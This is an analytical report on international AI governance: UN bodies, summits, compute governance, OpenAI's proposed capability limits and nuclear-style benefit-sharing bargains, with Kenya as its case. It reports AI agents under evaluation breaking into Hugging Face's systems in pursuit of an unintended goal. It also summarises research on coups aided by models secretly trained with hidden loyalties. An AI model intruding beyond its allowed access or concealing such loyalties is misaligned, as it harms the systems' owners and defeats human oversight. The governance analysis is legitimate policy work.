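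Money explains some of this difference. Britain's latest budget added £500 million for frontier AI testing, cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). Prime Minister Andy Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries. This could help Kenya learn about a dangerous model sooner, although Britain would presumably decide what to share.

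### The UN's scientific panel

The United Nations has created a body with much broader membership, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, over 2,600 people from more than 140 countries applied, and the General Assembly appointed 40 of them in February 2026. No more than two can have the same nationality. IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* lists nominees from Nigeria, Senegal, South Africa and Uganda, among other countries. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist.

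The UN's AI panel reviews existing research on non-military AI. It can't set rules or enforce standards, and it doesn't recommend policies. Several UN agencies provide its support staff. Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, writes in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that UN agencies working on AI compete for shrinking donor funding.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI produced its first report, the *Preliminary Report*, in three months, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua (2026). The panel warned that safeguards can't keep pace with what AI can do. It also noted that governments need evidence to act but may be too late by the time the evidence is clear.

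During the summer, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, the panel published a brief on the incident, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). According to the panel, the agents had a goal their developers didn't intend, the ability to pursue it and an environment that let them. The panel concluded that stopping these agents did not guarantee that people could control more capable ones, but it did not predict a severe loss of control.

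Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* argues that the panel hasn't shown it is free from corporate or government influence. According to Oweke, four of the 40 members work mainly for big American technology companies. However, members must disclose conflicts of interest, and the brief on OpenAI suggests that the panel is willing to criticise a leading developer.

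### Talks between governments

The UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and was open to all 193 member states. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) counts more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, the official summary gives lower figures of over 3,000 people and 163 national delegations. El Salvador and Estonia chaired the meeting. The Dialogue has no regulatory powers and is mandated to meet only once more, in New York in May 2027.

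Many governments were more interested in gaining access to AI than in overseeing it. In consultations before the meeting, governments ranked building countries' capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. EJIL: Talk! found that access was the only theme on which the meeting might produce commitments. This is understandable for countries short of doctors and teachers, but it means that including more countries in oversight won't necessarily put more pressure on developers.

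The United States did not support the Dialogue when the UN launched it in September 2025, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*, and took part in Geneva only at working level. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) says the process can't impose binding constraints on the United States or China. It says a Costa Rican proposal to make countries' rules compatible by 2027 is more promising. The proposal calls for shared terms, comparable risk categories and common incident reporting, which could make it easier for a health ministry to learn that a tool it uses had failed abroad.

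Earlier in the year, India hosted the AI Impact Summit. Britain, South Korea and France hosted the earlier summits in the series. At the leaders' session in India, Prime Minister Narendra Modi called for transparent safety rules, while Brazil warned that a few countries held most of the computing power, according to Digital Watch's *Leaders' Plenary* (2026). Each host organises its own summit, and the summits have no power over developers. *Leading Global Artificial Intelligence Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (Narayanan and Danish, 2026) argues that the UN's panel and Dialogue need to build on the Indian summit's momentum.

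Britain wants to use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to agree a proposed "Manchester Compact" on AI. Under its four principles, people would keep control of AI, developers would disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts would check their work, and AI would serve the public and be kept from bad actors. The AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting. Africa's low-income countries would be represented only through the African Union, which is a G20 member. Britain is seeking international agreement before introducing its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

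China has set up a separate World AI Cooperation Organization with 29 founding signatories. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* describes it as an infrastructure and capacity initiative aimed at the Global South. The organization has few African members. Some participants in a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise saw it as more about appearances than clear commitments.

The United States and China also hold talks without other countries. According to Asia Times, the risks of frontier models were due to be near the top of the agenda when their presidents met in September 2026. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the US announced a regular AI dialogue and a channel for discussing incidents. In November, President Trump said the two countries had agreed they needed "joint guardrails" but gave no details,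 according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). An agreement could make everyone safer, but no other country would have a right to know its terms.

### Whether poor infrastructure keeps countries out

Okolo and Raji argue that many countries struggle to take part in AI governance because of weak education, the emigration of skilled people, a lack of money, and poor internet access and computing infrastructure. Western countries also dominate many of the forums where governments make decisions. Song Haitao, a Chinese member of the UN panel, said in Geneva that uneven infrastructure and model development left the Global South short of capacity to carry out evaluations and safety audits and to set standards.

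Okolo and Raji don't test how much infrastructure matters compared with the other barriers. A statistical test would be difficult because indexes of countries' readiness for AI don't agree closely. *From Maturity Models to Ground Truth* (Albayaydh and Flechais, 2026) cites a comparison of seven such indexes, which found an average correlation of only 33 to 47 percent. A few countries provide a rougher test.

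Countries with more AI infrastructure don't always have a larger role in overseeing advanced AI. Kenya helped found the network of safety institutes and South Africa did not, although South Africa is the only African country where the big cloud providers offer AI chips. The United Arab Emirates wasn't a founding member either, despite having the world's highest rate of AI use and a deal for large numbers of chips. The European Union's companies run very few AI cloud regions, but the EU can still make rules for American developers because they want to sell to Europeans.

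Jurisdiction explains much more about who can compel a developer to act. California has jurisdiction because the companies are there, and the European Union has it because of its market. Britain has some of the world's best AI testers and good relations with the developers, but an American order still cut off its institute's British staff in June.

Testing depends more on staff and money. Renting 32 H100 chips for ten weeks of testing a year would cost about $108,000. If a Kenyan institute hired ten specialists at $50,000 each, salaries would cost almost five times as much as computing. The institute would also have to keep those specialists, and leading developers can pay much more than a ministry. Okolo and Raji cite an estimate that 42 percent of top AI researchers move abroad.

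Infrastructure indirectly affects which countries can take part in oversight. Students with poor connections and no access to computing are less likely to become specialists. Plentiful computing power also helped the United States become home to the leading developers, so American laws apply to them. But a new data centre in Nairobi would give Kenya no authority over a company in San Francisco, and would take years to increase the number of Kenyan specialists.

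A country can also take part without having much influence. Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports that participants in Geneva discussed language barriers, the lack of finance and the need to go beyond symbolic participation. France involved Kenya and four other partner countries in the G7 summit in June, which AI executives also attended. Yet the Global South had no say in the G7's "trusted partner" framework, according to The Next Web (2026). Okolo and Raji recommend training officials, paying for travel and rotating the leadership of international bodies, all of which would cost far less than a large data centre.

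A country's influence over international AI oversight may not protect people at home. Albayaydh and Flechais describe a household in Jordan, which has a data protection law and a national cybersecurity strategy. A domestic worker there may not know that a camera in the living room sends video to someone's phone, and she has no obvious place to complain. A Kenyan patient could be in a similar position if a clinic's AI tool gave bad advice, even if a Kenyan expert attended every international meeting.

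### Whether broad membership slows oversight

The main argument for keeping technical oversight to a few countries is speed. Governments help set the questions for the UN's climate and biodiversity panels, review their drafts and approve the summaries. Oweke writes that the climate panel's assessments take six to seven years and the biodiversity panel's about three. AI changes much faster. The UN panel found that the capacity of AI agents to handle software tasks doubles every four to seven months. If it doubles every $d$ months and a report takes $T$ months, then by publication it has grown by a factor of

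$$2^{T/d}$$

| Time to produce a report | Growth if capacity doubles every 7 months | Growth if it doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 1 year | 3.3 times | 8 times |
| 3 years | 35 times | 512 times |

The trend may not last three years, but even at the slower rate, a report that took that long would probably describe systems few people still used. Chatham House argues that smaller coalitions can avoid gridlock by agreeing on practical standards that others later adopt.

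A body can include many countries without letting them all approve its findings. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a council of 40 states and a separate committee of 15 to 20 technical experts. The UN's scientific panel on AI separates governments from the science further. The General Assembly appoints its members, but neither governments nor UN officials approve its reports. The panel published a brief on the Hugging Face break-in about two months after it happened, although such briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the panel's annual reports.

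This independence may reduce the panel's influence, because governments can more easily ignore findings they haven't approved. Developing countries wanted governments to have a larger role in guiding the panel and choosing its experts, while richer countries strongly opposed giving governments any way to influence it.

Small groups aren't always faster or more open. The US–China talks involve only two governments and have produced few public details. Small groups also leave out people who might notice problems. Kenya's reviewers found faults in Swahili answers that a team without Swahili speakers would probably have missed. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* argues that people in the Global South are among the most exposed to AI's harms but have had the least influence over the rules.

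Speed matters most in an emergency, when someone has to restrict a dangerous model within hours. A forum of 193 countries can't act that quickly, and only a government with authority over the developer can order the restriction. It is more practical for a broad group of countries to decide beforehand what counts as an emergency and to review the decision afterwards.

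## Whether concentrated computing power makes advanced AI easier or harder to govern

A government can stop a company from training a dangerous model only if it finds out in time. Compute governance means using the supply of AI chips and data centres to monitor or limit AI development. This is possible because a few companies and countries control most of that supply. But those companies and countries could also use this control for their own ends, and people elsewhere might be unable to stop them.

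### Why chips are easier to track than software

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the standard case for compute governance. Anyone can copy data, algorithms and finished models, but chips are physical objects, and frontier developers need thousands of them. The paper lists four properties that make chips useful for governance. Large groups of chips are detectable, because they fill big buildings and use a lot of electricity. Chips are also excludable, because a supplier can refuse to provide them. Their computing power is easy to measure. Very few companies can make them, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines that print the most advanced ones.

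Governments could therefore keep an international register of chips or require cloud companies to report large training runs. Sastry and colleagues also discuss hardware that would block a risky training run until several parties had approved it, although some ideas of this kind still need basic research.

The number of arithmetic operations used to train a model is roughly

$$C = N \times f \times u \times T$$

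where $N$ is the number of chips, $f$ is each chip's top speed in operations per second, $u$ is the fraction of that speed it reaches in practice and $T$ is the training time in seconds. California's SB 53 applies to models that took more than $10^{26}$ operations. An H100 running at 40 percent of its top speed does about $4 \times 10^{14}$ 16-bit operations a second, so reaching the threshold in 90 days takes about 32,500 of them. At 1.2 kilowatts each, they would use 39 megawatts, more than all the data centres operating in East Africa in 2025. It would be hard to hide something that size.

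But developers are learning to train good models with less computing. In December 2026, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than $10^{26}$ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that Anthropic now recommends a threshold of $10^{25}$. By the same calculation, a developer could reach that threshold in 90 days with about 3,250 H100s, which would cost 14 million dollars to rent at Hyperstack's price. Cassava planned to start with a similar number of chips, about 3,000, in South Africa. A regulator using the lower threshold would have to watch many more buildings in many more countries.

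backslashN (2026), writing in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, called this bad news for international agreements that rely on tracking compute. Another user replied that McCandlish had said "most" models, so the best ones, such as Fable and Mythos, may have used more. If so, tracking chips could still reveal who is building the most capable model, but it would be less useful for finding everyone who can build a dangerous one.

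### OpenAI's proposed capability limits

A smaller number of developers can also reach and keep an agreement more easily. Suppose each developer has a 5 percent chance of breaking its promise, independently of the others. The chance that all of them keep it is $0.95^n$, or 77 percent for five developers and 8 percent for fifty. The real chances aren't independent, because a developer that suspects a rival of cheating has a reason to cheat too, which makes it even harder for a large group to keep an agreement.

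On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed an agreement of this kind, in which AI developers would set shared limits on how far superintelligence (AI much more capable than people) may exceed human ability. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve, but a developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each one.

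The proposal relies on there being few frontier developers, but it would measure their models rather than their chips. Its suggested measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. If the model gives the correct next token a probability $p_i$ at each of $n$ points in a text, then

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i, \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

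$L$ is called the loss, and lower values are better. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Unlike a count of chips or operations, perplexity also reflects improvements in algorithms. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes someone at METR who prefers perplexity to compute alone for this reason.

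Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but described three problems with using loss as a limit. The first is that loss does not measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports his comparison of four OpenAI models.

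| Models compared | Loss | Capability scores calculated by Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | Almost the same | 127 and 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 and o3 | Lower (better) for GPT-4.5 | 137 and 149 |

A limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 was more capable. Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily make the loss look worse without weakening the model. His third is that a limit on the first stage of training would lead companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce AI that departs from what people intend. He also wants developers to track the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. A company would find it harder to manipulate all of these measures at once, but outsiders would also find it harder to check whether it had reached a limit.

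Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had earlier proposed a plan for slowing AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The plan starts with independent evaluators inside each company, followed by coordination among developers in democracies and then between governments worldwide. Amodei notes that companies would need government support for some of this coordination because it is legally difficult. Competition law generally stops rivals from agreeing to restrict what they produce.

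In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should be trusted to regulate itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race when Amodei proposed slowing it. A limit agreed between today's leaders could also protect them from new competitors. Even a small group can fail to agree on a limit that would preserve its members' current ranking. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China won't accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and wants the United States to threaten to restrict trade if China refuses a mutual deal.

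### What a small group could do with the best AI

Having only a few developers makes an agreement easier, but it also gives those few a lot of power. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar of the research group Forethought argue that advanced AI could make it easier to seize control of a country. Someone attempting a coup has always needed soldiers, officials and technicians to cooperate, and any of them could refuse or warn others. If AI could do their jobs, far fewer people would have to cooperate.

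Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey no one else. A company's leaders, or a few of its engineers, could secretly train a model to serve them while it appeared to work normally for everyone else. If the company then used that model to build the next one, the hidden loyalty could carry over. Finally, a small group could keep the best models to itself and use them to plan, hack and develop weapons that nobody else could match.

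Concentrated computing power increases all three dangers. If ten companies have similar models, a government can compare their advice and use one company's model to look for hidden behaviour in another's. If one company is far ahead, its competitors may not be able to understand or resist what its model does.

One reply is that a handful of rival companies is very different from a single one. OpenAI's essay *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and Brockman propose their limits, lists preventing a concentration of power among the benefits of competition. The United States and China also each have strong reasons to stop the other from getting too far ahead. But competition offers limited protection within a country, because the government can give orders to all the companies there.

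Sceptics can also point out that software has no weapons or territory, so a coup would still need control of police, soldiers and buildings. This makes an AI-enabled coup unlikely with current systems, but more likely if armies start to rely on autonomous weapons and AI commanders. Davidson and colleagues recommend training models to refuse to help with a coup, having outsiders audit them for hidden loyalties, and giving several groups access to the most powerful systems. Training a model to refuse does little against an insider who can retrain it, so the audits matter most.

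Spreading the technology more widely is also dangerous, because if a hundred companies could train models capable of attacking power grids, one careless company might cause a disaster. But having few developers doesn't guarantee that they are careful. The agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI, one of the world's best-resourced developers. Amodei warns that a more capable swarm of agents, with similarly bad aims, could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

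Accidents and reckless development are easier to prevent when computing power is in only a few places, because there is less to watch. To prevent abuse of power, however, no one person or government should be able to decide how that computing power is used. Governments could pursue both goals by leaving the chips concentrated and dividing control over them. For example, if a very large training run needed approval from the developer, its own government and an international body, none of them could start one in secret. But the countries where the chips are would have to give up some control, and they have shown little interest in that.

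People outside the countries where computing power is concentrated can't easily demand a say in AI's limits. In *Governance of superintelligence*, OpenAI wrote in 2023 that people around the world should decide democratically on these limits, but that it didn't yet know how to arrange this. As of 2026, people in Malawi, for example, still have no vote on them.

### Norway, Japan and Kenya

Poor infrastructure alone does not explain why so few countries control advanced AI. Norway and Japan have supplied nearly every home with electricity for decades, and almost everyone in Norway is online, but neither country has a frontier developer.

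| | Electricity and internet for most people | Capital | Access to advanced chips | Frontier or near-frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | Electricity only | Scarce and expensive | Legal but hard to afford | None |
| Norway | Yes | Plentiful | Legal and affordable | None |
| Japan | Yes | Plentiful | Legal and affordable | None |
| China | Yes | Plentiful | Restricted | Several |
| United States | Yes | Plentiful | Home of Nvidia | Several |

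Five countries are too few to prove much, but they show that good infrastructure isn't enough for a country to have a frontier AI developer. It may still be necessary, since every country with a frontier developer has a reliable grid.

How well a country's grid serves homes is also a poor guide to how quickly it can power a data centre. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compared the economics of AI data centres in ten countries, and Germany came last because projects there take longest. It ranked below India, where many people still have a poor electricity supply. They also report that Australia, Italy and South Korea, which all have excellent household electricity networks, have no major publicly known clusters of AI chips in operation.

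Developing advanced AI takes a great deal of capital. America's biggest technology companies will spend about 670 billion dollars on computing in 2026, roughly five times Kenya's annual national income. But having capital doesn't guarantee that a country will have its own AI developer. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, worth around 2 trillion dollars, could pay for about three years of that spending. It invests around the world instead, partly in American technology companies. Similarly, Japan's SoftBank is one of OpenAI's largest investors.

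Access to chips doesn't explain the difference between these countries well. Norway and Japan were among the 18 allies with no national cap under the Diffusion Rule. China has faced strict American chip controls for years, yet China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was only about three months behind the best public models in early December. The controls may have slowed China, but they didn't keep it from developing advanced AI.

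The supply of skilled people explains more. China has a very large number of AI researchers and engineers, and domestic companies big enough to employ them. Capital also matters, as Britain shows. DeepMind, one of the world's leading AI laboratories, started in London in 2010. Google, an American company, bought it four years later and owns the results of its research, though much of that research still takes place in London.

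Law determines who can give a frontier developer orders, though it rarely creates one. The European Union can set rules for American companies although it has less than 5 percent of the world's most powerful AI computing, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. Kenya has neither jurisdiction over the developers nor a market they need to keep.

### If every Kenyan household were connected

Kenya could supply electricity to every home and still have almost no AI computing power. Supplying the homes that now lack electricity would take much less power than a large data centre. About 13 million Kenyans have no electricity, or about 3.3 million households of four people. If these households used as much as newly connected families in Busia and Siaya, they would need about 35 million kilowatt-hours a month, half of what the first phase of the Olkaria data centre would have used.

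Suppose the 40 million Kenyans who have mobile internet coverage but don't use it came online, and each sent an AI assistant one request a day at 2 cents. They would spend about 290 million dollars a year, mostly with American and Chinese companies. This equals 0.04 percent of what the big American companies are spending on computing, too little to reduce their dominance or add much to it. Kenyans might gain a lot from better advice, but they would have no more control over the companies that provided it.

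Over several decades, infrastructure might matter more. In 2000, fewer than one in fifty people in China used the internet. Chinese companies are now close to the frontier of AI, and they could hardly have got there without hundreds of millions of online customers and engineers who grew up with computers. But China also had high savings, a vast domestic market and a government that kept many foreign competitors out. Kenya has about 4 percent as many people, so it would probably need to work with its neighbours to offer a comparably attractive market.

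Today's concentration of computing power comes mostly from the money, talent and companies already in the United States and China, so gaps in poor countries' infrastructure are not a major cause. Better connections would still help Kenyans use AI and eventually help train more people who could test it, but Kenya would need other ways to influence AI developers.

### A bargain modelled on nuclear safeguards

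One option is to offer countries access to AI in return for their cooperation in governing it. Benefit sharing means giving countries without frontier developers a share of AI's use, income or resources. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, by Clare, Manning and Dennis, divides the possibilities into sharing resources such as chips, sharing access to models, and sharing profits. Some supporters want benefit sharing to promote fairness or development. Others see it as a way to persuade more countries to accept limits on dangerous AI.

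The usual model for governing AI computing power is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. In exchange, countries that had them promised to work towards disarmament and to share peaceful nuclear technology. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes how the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks compliance by tracking all the nuclear material in a country, using seals and cameras to detect tampering, and sending inspectors. A similar agency for AI could count chips and inspect data centres.

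*Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) explains that the International Atomic Energy Agency can report a violation to the UN Security Council but can't punish anyone. The United States, Russia and China can veto action there. A comparable system for AI would therefore be weakest against the countries with the most computing power, the United States and China.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews further differences. AI develops faster than international institutions usually respond, and private companies play a much larger part. Critics discussed in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) add that governments disagree about how dangerous frontier AI is, and that software is harder to inspect than uranium. The paper replies that the IAEA's first safeguards were also narrow, covering only research reactors and small power reactors,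 and expanded over time. This precedent is encouraging, but AI may advance too quickly to allow decades for similar expansion.

A bigger problem is that low-income countries have little to trade. In the 1960s, fairly rich countries such as Sweden that agreed not to build nuclear weapons gave up something they could realistically have built. Malawi couldn't train a frontier model, so its promise not to train one has little value to anyone else. It could promise not to host unmonitored data centres, and that promise would become more valuable if useful models needed fewer chips. Its support could also make an agreement more legitimate, but neither is likely to persuade the United States to give up much.

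The terms of an international agreement could easily become one-sided. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews a proposal under which certified countries would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. This would give Japan a reason to take part in the negotiations, but a country with no other source of AI would have to accept whatever the others decided. It might also fail to get certified because it lacked inspectors, even if nobody there was doing anything dangerous.

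The countries with AI could break their side of the bargain too. The nuclear powers still have their weapons more than fifty years after they promised to work towards disarmament. The order against Anthropic in June showed that a government can end foreigners' access to a hosted model within hours. Poor countries would be safer with benefits that are hard to take back, such as chips already in the country or models they can download. But *The Open-Weight Paradox* suggests penalizing serious violations by cutting off access to shared computing power. Negotiators would have to choose how much access to make permanent, since permanent access can't be withdrawn as a penalty.

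### Shared compute, cheap access and taxes on AI

The most ambitious proposals would create a new institution. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests a Frontier AI Collaborative that would pool members' money, acquire or develop models, and distribute them to countries that commercial developers serve badly. If members voted on what it built, poorer countries could also gain some influence over how models behave. However, the richest members would provide most of the money and probably expect most of the votes.

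Draft treaties tend to be vaguer about benefits than about limits. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) includes an article on benefit sharing, but it only requires countries to collaborate in good faith on effective measures, so a government that contributed nothing could easily claim to have complied.

Subsidised access would be simpler and fairly cheap. About 240 million people in low-income countries are online. If each sent one request a day at 2 cents, the cost would be around 1.8 billion dollars a year, or 0.3 percent of what the big American companies are spending on computing in 2026. That cost would fall as prices dropped. Developers could treat the subsidy as a way to win future customers, and governments could choose which languages and public services to support first. But a subsidy would give people access to AI without any say over it, and could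 leave them dependent on a supplier that might later raise its prices.

Countries could also raise money themselves by taxing AI use. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a surcharge on the tokens people buy. The country where someone uses the model would collect the tax, even if the data centre were abroad. Cloud companies would check developers' token counts, since developers might otherwise underreport them. If direct checks failed, the cloud company would use a standard estimate for that kind of model, then inspect more closely.

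Microsoft estimates that about 3 million Kenyans use AI. If each sent five requests a day at 2 cents each, a 10 percent tax would raise about 11 million dollars a year. Most of them probably use free services, and a tax based on price would raise nothing from those. Even if only a tenth of the requests were paid for, Kenya would get 1.1 million dollars a year, enough to employ the ten specialists described earlier and rent the chips they would need to test models.

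Developers would probably pass at least part of the tax on to customers, including clinics and small businesses. Amharic speakers would pay more than English speakers for the same answer, because their text takes more tokens. Irwin and colleagues suggest different rates for different languages to deal with this. People who run a downloaded model on their own computer would be hard to tax.

Kenya already charges value-added tax on digital services from abroad, so taxing foreign AI companies wouldn't be entirely new. But an American cloud company with no data centre in Kenya would have less reason than Safaricom to cooperate with the government, especially if the US government opposed the tax. African governments would have a better chance of collecting the tax if they introduced it together, since a company would have to give up many markets to avoid it.
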